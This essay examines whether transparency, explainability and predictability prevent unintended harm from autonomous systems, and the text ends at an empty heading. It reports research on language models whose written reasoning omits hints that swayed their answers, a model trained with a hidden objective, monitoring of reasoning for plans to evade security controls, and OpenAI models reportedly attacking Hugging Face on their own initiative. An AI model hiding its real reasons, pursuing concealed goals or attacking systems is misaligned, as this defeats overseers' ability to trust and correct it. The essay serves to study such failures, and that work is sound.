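# Can transparency prevent the unintended consequences of autonomous systems? Explainability, predictability and the alternatives

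## What do transparency, unsupervised operation and unintended consequences mean?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts on its surroundings without waiting for a person to approve what it does. Self-driving cars are a familiar example, but surgical robots, some weapons, programs that decide on loans and software agents that write and run code can also work this way. These systems sometimes cause harm that neither their makers nor their users wanted. Engineers, lawmakers and ethicists have mostly responded by calling for transparency, meaning that people should be able to find out how a system works, why it acted as it did and what it is likely to do next. It is harder to say whether this knowledge prevents the harm, partly because authors use the key terms differently.

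### Acting without review

Unsupervised operation means that a system acts without a person reviewing each action before it takes effect. It is different from "unsupervised learning", which means training a program on data without labels. A label is the answer the program should learn to produce, such as the word "cat" for a photograph of a cat. How a system is trained doesn't determine whether people supervise its operation. For example, a company may let a car drive alone after training its vision software on millions of labelled images, and a bank may have a clerk check every result from a program that was trained on unlabelled records to sort customers.

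ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international vocabulary for the field, calls a system "autonomous" only if it can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside control. A system that merely runs without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". By this definition, hardly any car on the road is autonomous. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft engineering standard on transparency, uses a looser definition that is closer to ordinary speech. It calls a system autonomous if it can make decisions itself in response to some input, with more or less human involvement.

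Unsupervised operation also comes in degrees, and users often choose the degree. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each step or can run with automatic approval. According to figures cited by CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, new users approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rises above 40% as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they still supervise it, but by watching and stepping in rather than checking each step. A bad step can therefore take effect before anybody looks at it.

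The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, treats the decision to give up human checks as a dilemma. If a self-driving car has to consult a person before it classifies an object or brakes, its owner gets little of the benefit of a car that drives itself. That benefit may well include safety, since many road accidents come from human error. If the car doesn't have to consult anyone, the people around it bear the risk of its mistakes. Wheeler finds the same dilemma in surgery. A robot may come to cut more accurately than a human surgeon while using far more of the patient's data, which is a reason to let it work unsupervised, but it is hard to say who would be responsible when it goes wrong.

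His main example is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit her while driving itself with a safety driver on board. The car's sensors detected the woman pushing a bicycle across the road about six seconds before impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About one second before impact, it computed that the car needed to brake hard, but no automatic emergency braking was available. Engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake erratically, and Uber had switched off the manufacturer's own braking system so that the two would not conflict. Nothing had malfunctioned, but even with a person in the car, nobody was reviewing the classifications that its response depended on.

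### Where unintended harm comes from

An unintended consequence is an effect of building or using a system that its makers and users did not aim for. Some are welcome, but others are harmful, and transparency is supposed to prevent those. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023), Ibo van de Poel distinguishes three broad causes of unintended effects.

The simplest cause of unintended consequences is lack of due care. Someone could have foreseen the effect but didn't consider it, or foresaw it and did nothing. Van de Poel describes the lock-out switch on a chain saw, which keeps the chain still unless the user presses both the switch and the rear handle. This makes users much less likely to cut their own hands. A manufacturer who sold a saw without any such guard could have foreseen the injuries.

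Epistemic ignorance is a lack of knowledge that reasonable care would not have remedied. Satellite navigation is a plausible everyday example. Andrada, Clowes and Smart point out in *Varieties of Transparency* that heavy use of it can change how well people find their own way. An engineer working on the first receivers might have diligently tested the accuracy, the maps and the batteries and still had no reason to ask how the device might affect users' sense of direction.

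An outcome is indeterminate when it depends on events that have not happened and on choices that other people have yet to make. Social media platforms once won praise for their openness, but the consultancy Cambridge Analytica later used Facebook data for political targeting. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, cite this case as a sign that well-meant openness can have unintended consequences. More research can reduce ignorance, but when a platform first opened its data, even a careful engineer could not have found out whether the data would later be used for political targeting, because nobody had made that decision yet.

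The boundaries are blurry, as van de Poel admits. After harm occurs, people will argue about whether more care would have caught the problem. In Tempe, the engineers knew that the car could not brake for itself in an emergency, which suggests a lack of care. They may not have known that the software would fail to settle on how to classify a woman with a bicycle, and people can disagree about whether they should have known. Courts face a similar question when they assess foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. Strict liability, a duty to pay without any proof of carelessness, exists partly to avoid this question.

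Van de Poel's main claim is that AI increases ignorance and indeterminacy in particular, because artificial agents are autonomous, interactive and adaptive. By autonomous, he means that they can adjust their own behaviour without human interference, which is a weaker requirement than the ISO/IEC one. They are interactive because they pick up signals from their environment and also change it. Together, these two properties make them adaptive, meaning that they alter their own functioning in response to what they pick up. How such a system works next year therefore depends on its design, how people use it and everything it encounters in the meantime. Indeterminacy arises because the designers do not control that history, and ignorance arises because they usually cannot work out in advance where it will lead.

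The argument seems right for systems that keep learning after release. It is weaker for the many systems that developers train once and then leave fixed until the next update; ISO/IEC lists continuous learning as a separate concept, not as something every AI system does. The argument still partly applies to fixed systems, because they encounter new situations and change the habits of the people around them, but much of the openness then comes from their surroundings. Van de Poel also does not decide whether the future of an adaptive system is truly open or merely unknown. He thinks it is at least unknown, because engineers who could predict how a system would develop would not need to build one that learns.

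Van de Poel supports the usual advice to design AI around human values such as fairness and the prevention of harm, but he sees it as a way to increase due care. It will reduce the harm that comes from carelessness but leave much of the rest, so he proposes keeping systems correctable after release.

### Reasons and expectations

"Transparency" is the loosest of the terms. The European Commission's expert group on AI made it one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019, but Andrada and colleagues complain that the group did not define it further. They also show that the word has two nearly opposite uses. Philosophers of technology call a tool transparent when a skilled user stops noticing it and sees through it to the task, as a practised driver does with a steering wheel. In AI ethics, transparency means that people can see into the system. Debates about preventing harm concern only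 the second use, which itself covers several things. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, treats transparency as a general heading that includes explainability and predictability, and this is the most convenient way to use the term.

Explainability is the degree to which people can get a true and understandable account, usually afterwards, of why a system acted as it did. Under the ISO/IEC definition, which the responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, reproduces in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, an explanation answers the question "Why?" but need not show that the action was the best one available.

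Different audiences need different accounts of a system's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues distinguish five audiences: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A frightened patient with a care robot, for example, needs a different account from an engineer with the robot's logs. In the draft standard, "explainability" covers only what non-experts can follow, which is narrower than its usual meaning. For any audience, the account should also be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the behaviour. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that language models, the programs behind chatbots, can imitate the explanation a human would give without supplying the real one.

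Predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate a system's behaviour or results before it acts. ISO/IEC define it through the reliable assumptions that people can make about a system's output. These expectations are useful mainly to whoever must decide whether to switch the system on, rely on it or stay out of its way. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of military AI, Holland Michel (2020) pairs the demand that AI do what people expect with the demand that it do so for reasons they can understand.

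A system's failures can be explainable without being predictable, or the reverse. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and holds that it matters whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether someone can explain it later. Suppose the robot stopped at a puddle, and its logs show that the camera software mistook a reflection for a hole in the pavement. That may fully explain the failure, yet nobody could have warned the customer that morning. Now suppose instead that the operator knows from records of thousands of trips that the robot fails on about one wet day in five. The operator can send a van when it rains, even without being able to explain any of the failures.

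A system can be unpredictable in its details but fairly predictable in its results. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, its programmers could not foresee its individual moves. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) argues that if they had been able to, Deep Blue could not have played better than they did. The programmers could still be confident that its moves would tend towards a win. For safety, the results are often what matter, though in a car, unlike in chess, a detail can be fatal.

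Disclosure means publishing or handing over information about a system, such as test results, documentation or incident reports. A firm can disclose thousands of pages about a system that nobody can explain or predict, or disclose nothing about a system it understands well.

### How transparency became the usual remedy

The ideal of transparency is older than its application to AI. Larsson and Heintz trace it to the anti-corruption campaigns of the 1990s and the financial crises and corporate scandals that followed, after which the European Union passed a Transparency Directive in 2004. They also show that the word's appearances in an index of scientific journals rose from almost none before 1970 to nearly 7,000 in 2018. That rise should be read with some caution, because the word is most common in physics and materials science, and physicists usually use it to mean that light passes through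 something. Larsson and Heintz suggest that because people speak of understanding as seeing ("I see what you mean"), transparency sounds good before anyone has asked what it achieves, and a "black box" sounds sinister.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky already asked for both kinds of knowledge in 2014. They imagine a bank whose program recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The program never receives an applicant's race, yet approvals for black applicants keep falling. If the program is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. With a simpler design, such as a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it relies on the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas. AI systems that take over such work should therefore be "transparent to inspection". They should also be "predictable to those they govern", so that applicants, and not just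 the bank's engineers, can predict their decisions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this to the law, where judges follow precedent even when a fresh decision might be better, because people can only write contracts and plan their lives if they know roughly what a court will do.

Within a few years, most ethical guidelines for AI called for transparency. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies, 88% of them released after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, more than any other principle, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Guidelines that gave a purpose for transparency presented it mainly as a way to minimise harm and improve AI. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) also found that transparency was the most frequent principle in the United States, Canada and much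 of Europe and Asia.

These counts show agreement only on the word "transparency". Jobin and colleagues grouped explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure under it, and they found wide variation in what the guidelines wanted people to reveal, from source code to investments. They put redress and the chance to challenge a decision under fairness, and liability under responsibility, so the survey does not show whether the issuers thought transparency worked better than those alternatives. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of the documents. The remedy is also still being developed. ISO and IEC published the first edition of their technical specification on explainability, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), only in September 2025.

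Winfield and colleagues give three reasons for transparency: people need it to discover how and why a system went wrong, users need it to understand what they are dealing with, and accountability is impossible without it. The second reason connects explanation with prediction. Someone who can ask a care robot "What would you do if I fell down?" begins to learn how it will behave, and can notice a bad answer before a fall happens.

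Accountability means that one party must justify its conduct to another, which can judge it and impose consequences. It includes answerability, the duty to give reasons to a body entitled to demand them. Contestability, the ability of affected people to have an outcome reviewed and changed, depends on much of the same information. The rejected mortgage applicant can sue, but will struggle to win if neither side can establish what the program responded to. Critics of transparency who would rather rely on courts or regulators still have to say where the evidence will come from.

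The strongest argument for transparency is probably that it helps investigators find out what went wrong. In Tempe, they could reconstruct the last six seconds, including the changing classifications and the lack of braking, because they had access to what the software had computed. Without that access, the public would have known little more than that a car hit a woman in the dark. Winfield and colleagues take aviation as their model. Trusted investigators study an aircraft's flight data recorder after an accident, a process they credit with contributing to commercial flying's outstanding safety record. They consider an equivalent recorder essential for autonomous systems, but grant that transparency is hard to design into neural networks and systems that keep learning. Recorders help only later flights, and only if the same fault could recur and somebody acts on the findings.

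## What can explanations of a system's behaviour do to prevent harm?

Explanations of an AI system can protect its later users, much as flight recorders protect later passengers. Many people hope that explanations can also stop harm before it happens, because a doctor, loan officer or engineer will read one, notice that something is wrong and intervene. This works only if the explanation is faithful and reaches someone with the power to act, and if that person understands it, sees the fault and still has time to respond. The chances of success depend partly on the kind of explanation.

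### Five kinds of explanation

Some explanations cover a whole model and others a single output. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* also distinguishes between models that people can understand directly and opaque models that somebody analyses afterwards.

A model simple enough to read needs no separate explanation, because readers can see how it gets from any input to its output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, built one that estimates apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. It starts with a fixed amount and adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Anyone who knows these numbers can work out what the model will estimate for any apartment, including an unusual one.

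Feature attribution addresses the narrower question of how much each input contributed to a particular output. A common version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose an opaque program prices an ordinary apartment with one bathroom and 800 square feet at $1,000,000, and another with two bathrooms and 1,200 square feet at $1,850,000. The analyst wants to divide the $850,000 difference between the extra bathroom and the extra space.

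To do so, the analyst changes one feature of the ordinary apartment at a time. Adding only the bathroom raises the price to $1,350,000, and adding only the space raises it to $1,400,000. Those increases come to $750,000, which is $100,000 short, because this program pays a bonus for having both. Whichever feature the analyst adds second collects the bonus, so the method averages over the possible orders:

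| Order | Credit to the bathroom | Credit to the space |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom first | $350,000 | $500,000 |
| Space first | $450,000 | $400,000 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $400,000 | $450,000 |

The two averages add up to exactly $850,000. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software often estimates the average from a sample of those orderings. The result also depends on which apartment the analyst treats as ordinary, and it doesn't show whether a bathroom ought to be worth that much.

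A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. The usual method is to search for the smallest change to the input that gives the other outcome. A rejected borrower might learn that the program would have approved the loan if debts had taken up 35% of income instead of 42%, which gives the borrower something to aim for. But one rejection can have many true counterfactuals. The program might also have approved the loan if the borrower had lived in another district, and a lender could choose to mention only the debts.

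Researchers can also study a neural network's internal parts to find out which computations produced an output. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers look for groups of units that respond to something recognisable, trace how these groups affect one another, and alter or switch off a group to see whether the output changes as expected. A set of parts that does a particular job is called a circuit.

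Finally, many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This is by far the easiest kind of explanation to read, but it can misdescribe how the model reached its answer, even when the answer is right. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Inside the network, the researchers found something like a lookup table for rough sums ("near 36 plus near 60") working alongside a separate calculation. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it instead described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

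### Faithfulness

According to Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation must identify every factor that mattered to the result and correctly describe how those factors worked together, though it may skip minor computations. One way to test a step in a written explanation is to replace it with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the step probably did not affect it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the design and repeats it on other models. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a statement that a professor favours option C or an answer key placed in the data around the question. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint has evidently influenced it, and the experimenter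 checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's experiments, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training by trial and reward made a model use hints more, its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not do clearly better. It also depended heavily on the kind of hint. It was 79.4% when the hint claimed unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% when the hint said that the model had chosen the same option before. This is mildly good news for prevention, since the more alarming of these two influences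 showed up in the reasoning more often.

These percentages are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study against 39% in Anthropic's, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A second method of judging the same 10,276 answers gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Still, every model sometimes changed its answer because of a hint that its reasoning did not mention.

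An explanation can leave something out without being false, as Zaman and Srivastava argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). Any short text about a huge computation has to omit things. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test, from three fairly small models, and replaced it with three dots. In many of their settings, more than a fifth of the answers then changed, so the reasoning had influenced those answers even though it never mentioned the hint. They also let the models try each question repeatedly. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, though the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was an answer key in the data or a visual mark beside an option.

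So the hint test probably overstates how often written reasoning is false. This matters less for preventing harm, because a supervisor usually sees only one account of an action. If that account omits the factor that is about to cause harm, the supervisor may miss it, even if a later attempt might have included it.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions too. The problem may be worse in autonomous agents, which get much of their information from emails, files and web pages rather than from the person instructing them. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) put the same clue about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned. When an answer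 followed the preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the clue came through the tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

Telling a model to disclose the hints it receives can make its answers less accurate. In an experiment in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), an explicit instruction to report hints raised acknowledgment from 51.4% to 86.4%. It also made the models follow the misleading hints more often, and the share of correct answers fell from 43.6% to 27.7%.

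Newer models may reveal less of their reasoning in writing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Kahn reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (2026) that part of its reasoning is never put into words. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that monitors can learn less from Astra's written reasoning than from its predecessor's.

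Studying a model's internal parts avoids relying on the model's own account and can be used to check it. But *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that tracing the circuits behind a long piece of reasoning takes a lot of computing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that researchers often find one mechanism without knowing whether others contribute to the same behaviour. Even a mechanism confirmed by experiment may not let them control what the model does.

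It is also hard to tell when an internal explanation is right. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing the signals from the rest of the network with stand-ins, such as zeros or averages, and checking how much of the behaviour survives, but the stand-ins also change the conditions in which the circuit works. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size and shows that the usual score can favour the one that reproduces the model's real behaviour less well. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a faithful circuit can be too large for anyone to understand, while a small one may miss a pathway that becomes active only on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that safety engineers worry about. The survey describes these limits as open problems, not fundamental barriers.

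Some researchers still rely on written reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on the technique and found that 21.7% treated the written steps as an account of what the model was actually doing. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 14 of 37 did so. Barez and colleagues imagine a car whose vision software detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign, while the car's written reasoning describes the road as clear. Engineers who trusted the text would look for the wrong fault.

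### Readers

A faithful explanation is useful only if it reaches someone who can evaluate it. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives the example of a program that diagnoses a brain tumour and highlights the parts of the scan that counted most. A physician may be able to judge whether those are sensible places to look, but the patient almost certainly can't. Likewise, a borrower who learns that a high debt-to-income ratio counted against the application can't tell whether the ratio was high enough to justify a refusal.

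Chatbot users may never see the useful part of the explanation. Young did a rough keyword search and found the hint mentioned in the working text about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only about 28.6% of the time. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. A company that shows its customers only the final answer is therefore withholding most of these admissions, intentionally or not.

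Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how people respond to a faithful explanation once it reaches them, in four experiments with about 3,800 participants recruited online. The participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model had two inputs for some participants and eight for others. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

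The readable two-input model helped people guess its predictions, but it did not make them follow good predictions more closely, even though most would have done better by copying the model. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, because it added the full amount for each extra bathroom and took no account of the single bedroom. Surprisingly, people who could see this in the numbers corrected the error less than people who couldn't.

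The effect appeared again when the researchers cut all prices to a tenth to check that New York prices hadn't confused people. It vanished in the third experiment, where participants estimated the prices themselves before seeing the model. In the fourth, it appeared only among participants who weren't warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people failed to notice how odd the apartment was because the numbers overloaded them.

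The participants were members of the public paid a dollar or two for a task with nothing at stake, and the model was a single simple formula. An engineer whose job is to find faults might do much better. But the results are evidence against the assumption that showing people how a model works will make them better at catching its mistakes. A later study, *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), reports similar evidence from a different task. People judged whether a program had correctly turned questions into database queries, and more detail about how the program worked made little difference to how often they were right.

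Some faults don't show up in explanations. Robbins describes a program that classifies moles as malignant or harmless. It beats dermatologists overall but is bad at recognising cancer on dark skin. The program doesn't use skin colour as a reason for its classifications, so a doctor could read a reasonable explanation for each image and never discover the problem. A table of error rates by skin tone would show it.

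### Time to act

In Tempe, no explanation would have helped the safety driver in the last second before impact. Robbins makes a similar point about automated driving in general, where a person may be unable to grasp the situation quickly enough to act. For fast systems, then, either somebody has to find the fault before release or another program has to read the explanation.

The second option is already in use for language models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring written reasoning for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring only actions and final outputs. This is a good reason to take written reasoning seriously despite the hint experiments. A monitor only needs the text to contain a warning sign often enough, and early enough to block the action. For example, a written plan to get round a security control is a useful warning even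 if the model omits half of its reasons.

So far, though, the clearest benefits of explanations have often come after the harm was done. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Kahn quotes a policy expert who regards the models' written reasoning as one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. That may help to prevent future attacks, though it came too late to prevent this one.

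### Robbins's case against requiring explanations

Robbins accepts that explanations can be useful but objects to a general principle that AI must be "explicable", meaning able to provide them. He takes its purpose to be human control, since people who know which considerations led to a decision can accept, ignore, challenge or overrule it.

His first objection is that the principle applies to the wrong thing. He demands a reason when his daughter hits her brother, but doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. Requiring children to be explicable would be silly, because the need for a reason comes from what the child has done and whom it has harmed. Similarly, a loan refusal needs an explanation whether a clerk or a computer made the decision, but a chess move doesn't.

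A blanket rule would therefore exclude useful systems for no good reason. Robbins mentions software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. He thinks people should judge it on accuracy alone, since the worst it can do is miss a case that the operator might have missed anyway. But operators might come to rely on the software and listen less carefully themselves, a risk he partly acknowledges in a footnote.

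The catch in Robbins's title concerns decisions that do need reasons. To use an explanation of a refused loan, someone must be able to tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. But he argues that if the lender already knows which considerations are acceptable, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. He concludes that opaque systems should not make such decisions.

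The first objection seems right about loans, where everyone knows in advance which decisions matter. It fits autonomous systems less well. A self-driving car classifies thousands of objects on every trip, and hardly any of those classifications needs a justification. But if one leads to a death, it is too late to start recording the system's reasons. Robbins concedes that it would be very hard to show that a particular program carries no risk of harm, which suggests deciding whether to require explanations for each kind of use rather than for each decision.

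The catch is less serious than it looks, because people can recognise a bad reason without being able to write a complete list of good ones. A lender may know that income and debt are relevant and that race is not, yet not know how much weight to give income and debt. Machine learning can estimate those weights from past loans. A system that learns from data can also be simple enough for people to read. The apartment model learned its main numbers from sales data, and they fit in one sentence.

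### Readable models and faults found early

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should stop explaining black box models for high-stakes decisions. She says a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it always agreed with the model, people could use it instead of the model. If it agrees nine times out of ten, it is wrong in the tenth case, and the reader doesn't know which case that is. Where a decision can seriously hurt someone, Rudin would therefore use a model that people can read directly. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age, income or previous convictions.

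Mittelstadt describes the same difficulty with simplified stand-ins for opaque models, which get less accurate as they get simpler or have to cover more cases. There is also some evidence that simple models can be as accurate as complicated ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies that found this, and their own model with two inputs was almost exactly as accurate as the version with eight.

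The best-known example of a readable model preventing harm comes from medicine. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another program, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that this was wrong and would be dangerous to act on. Asthma patients with pneumonia had done well because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern and decided not to use it on patients. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and several colleagues retold the story in a 2015 paper on a newer kind of readable model that was about as accurate as opaque ones.

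In this case the explanation met every condition: it was faithful, it reached doctors who understood it, the error was obvious to them, and no patient had yet been sent home because of that error. In the apartment experiments, the researchers found their odd apartments by looking at the model's numbers and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they remark would have been harder with an opaque model. The same numbers distracted the participants. Readable models seem to be most helpful to people looking for faults before release and least helpful to people busy using the system.

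Researchers have begun to practise finding hidden faults in networks that nobody can read directly. Anthropic deliberately trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. Their tools included searches of the training data as well as study of the network's internal parts, so their success can't be credited to explanations alone. A planted fault is also easier to look for than one that may not exist.

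Rudin's advice is hard to follow for driving, surgery or conversation, where the input is a stream of pixels or words and no short formula comes close to working. Some developers are trying to build readability into larger systems. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a strict test for such a model's attributions. They must correctly predict what happens when someone changes the parts they refer to, and training must have prepared the model for such changes. An explanation that passed this test would be more trustworthy, but someone would still have to recognise any fault it revealed.

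With asthma, that was easy, because doctors already knew the rule was wrong. Robbins imagines a harder case, in which a diagnostic program turns out to rely on a very specific eye colour. Even if the explanation is perfectly faithful, the doctor can't tell without a study whether the link between eye colour and the disease is real or a coincidence.

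## How well can the behaviour of an autonomous system be predicted?

Researchers could measure how often the eye-colour program's diagnoses are right, and for which patients, even if nobody found out why eye colour matters. A doctor who had those figures would know when to rely on the program and when to order another test. Such knowledge has an advantage over most explanations because people can have it before the system acts.

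### Predicting results instead of actions

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues, proposes a field of research devoted to predicting whether a system's result will be acceptable, without predicting every action that leads to it. A passenger about to cross foggy mountains in a self-driving car doesn't need to know where the car will brake, but would like to know whether it will arrive safely. Sometimes a full forecast would defeat the purpose. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech hopes for wording it didn't expect, but wants to know beforehand that the speech won't insult anyone.

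The paper uses "validity" to mean how good a result is by a measure that people can check, such as safe arrival or a correct answer. One way to predict validity is to train a separate predictor on records of past cases, including the task, the system, the user and the outcome. The predictor doesn't need to be able to do the task or have access to the system's inner workings. It can also use information that the system never receives, such as a stronger system's failure at the same task. People can make these predictions too, and some systems estimate their own chance of success. In debates about autonomous weapons, people distinguish between technical, operational and outcome predictability, whereas this proposal covers any measurable result.

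### Measuring unpredictability

To compare systems, the researchers need a way to score forecasts. Their main example is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If a forecaster gives a car an 80% chance of arriving safely, the penalty is 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many trips, a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true probability.

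A system's unpredictability, Q, is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in a chosen family can achieve:

Q = min E[S(p̂(i, s, u), v)]

Here p̂ is a predictor that gives the probability of success when user u gives task i to system s, v is the actual result, S is the penalty, E is the average over the situations in which people use the system, and "min" is the minimum over a family of predictors. These predictors are restricted to limited data, time or computing power, because a more powerful predictor may find a pattern that a simple one misses. A machine that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly predictable in theory, but finding the perfect predictor may take more computing power than anyone has.

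The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. All of them are 62.5% valid on average over the same mix of roads and weather, so a ranking by average performance would rank them equally. But car A's performance depends mostly on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is. A simple S-shaped formula with one input predicts either car's performance quite well. The formula needs both inputs for C and D. The performance of E and F follows a pattern that no such formula captures, if it follows one at all.

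Suppose for simplicity that each trip either succeeds or fails. Someone who knows only the average will forecast 62.5% for every trip and get an expected Brier score of about 0.23. A simple formula can hardly improve on that for E and F, but for A it could bring the score close to zero, and the owner could avoid most of the failures by staying off winding roads.

Some uncertainty may remain however good the predictor is. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best forecast is 0.7. Seven times in ten the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09, and three times in ten it is 0.7², or 0.49, so the expected Brier score is 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.9 or 0.5 would raise it to 0.25. If the event is random, no amount of data will bring the expected score below 0.21. But we can't tell from the score alone whether the event is random or the predictor lacks an important input. Car E's failures might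 be random, or they might depend on something nobody recorded, such as the state of its tyres.

A predictable system can still perform badly. A car that crashes on every trip has an unpredictability of zero, just like a car that never crashes. The paper therefore recommends weighing unpredictability against expected validity.

### The validity envelope

Car A could be useful despite its mediocre average if it drove only where it works. The paper calls the situations in which a system will predictably work its validity envelope. Formally, this is the largest set of situations in which the predicted validity is at least a threshold ω and the average penalty for the predictions is at most a limit σ. The second condition guards against overconfidence. A predictor could meet the first condition by predicting 99% success everywhere, but if the car succeeds on 62.5% of trips, those predictions will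 incur an average penalty of about 0.37, so a limit of 0.02 would rule them out.

Both conditions are averages, so the definition is laxer than it looks. Suppose a car always succeeds on 900 clear-weather trips and always fails on 100 foggy ones, and the predictor knows this. If the required success rate is 99%, the largest qualifying set contains all 900 clear trips and nine foggy ones, because 900 out of 909 is just over 99%. The set therefore includes nine trips on which the predictor knows the car will fail. The paper allows for other formulations, and a sensible engineer would apply the threshold to each kind of trip separately.

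An envelope also depends on people identifying the right conditions in advance. In Tempe, a predictor based only on bends and fog could not have identified the trip on which a woman would push a bicycle across the road.

### Whether prediction matters more than explanation

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives several reasons for ranking prediction above later explanation. Only a forecast lets people decline a task, choose another system or put a person in charge before anything goes wrong. Human supervisors also need to know when a system is likely to fail so that they know when to watch it closely. Forecasts are easier to check than explanations. If a predictor forecasts a safe arrival, everyone can see at the end of the trip whether it was right, but people can rarely observe the true reason for a system's action. The paper adds that foreseeability matters for liability.

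The point about checking is a good one, because models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced them. But prediction can miss dangers too, as the pneumonia case shows. A predictor trained and tested on the hospital records would have supported treating asthma patients as low-risk, and it would have failed only once hospitals acted on this and sent them home. Doctors who read the asthma rule could see the danger before any patients were sent home.

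### What a perfect test record proves

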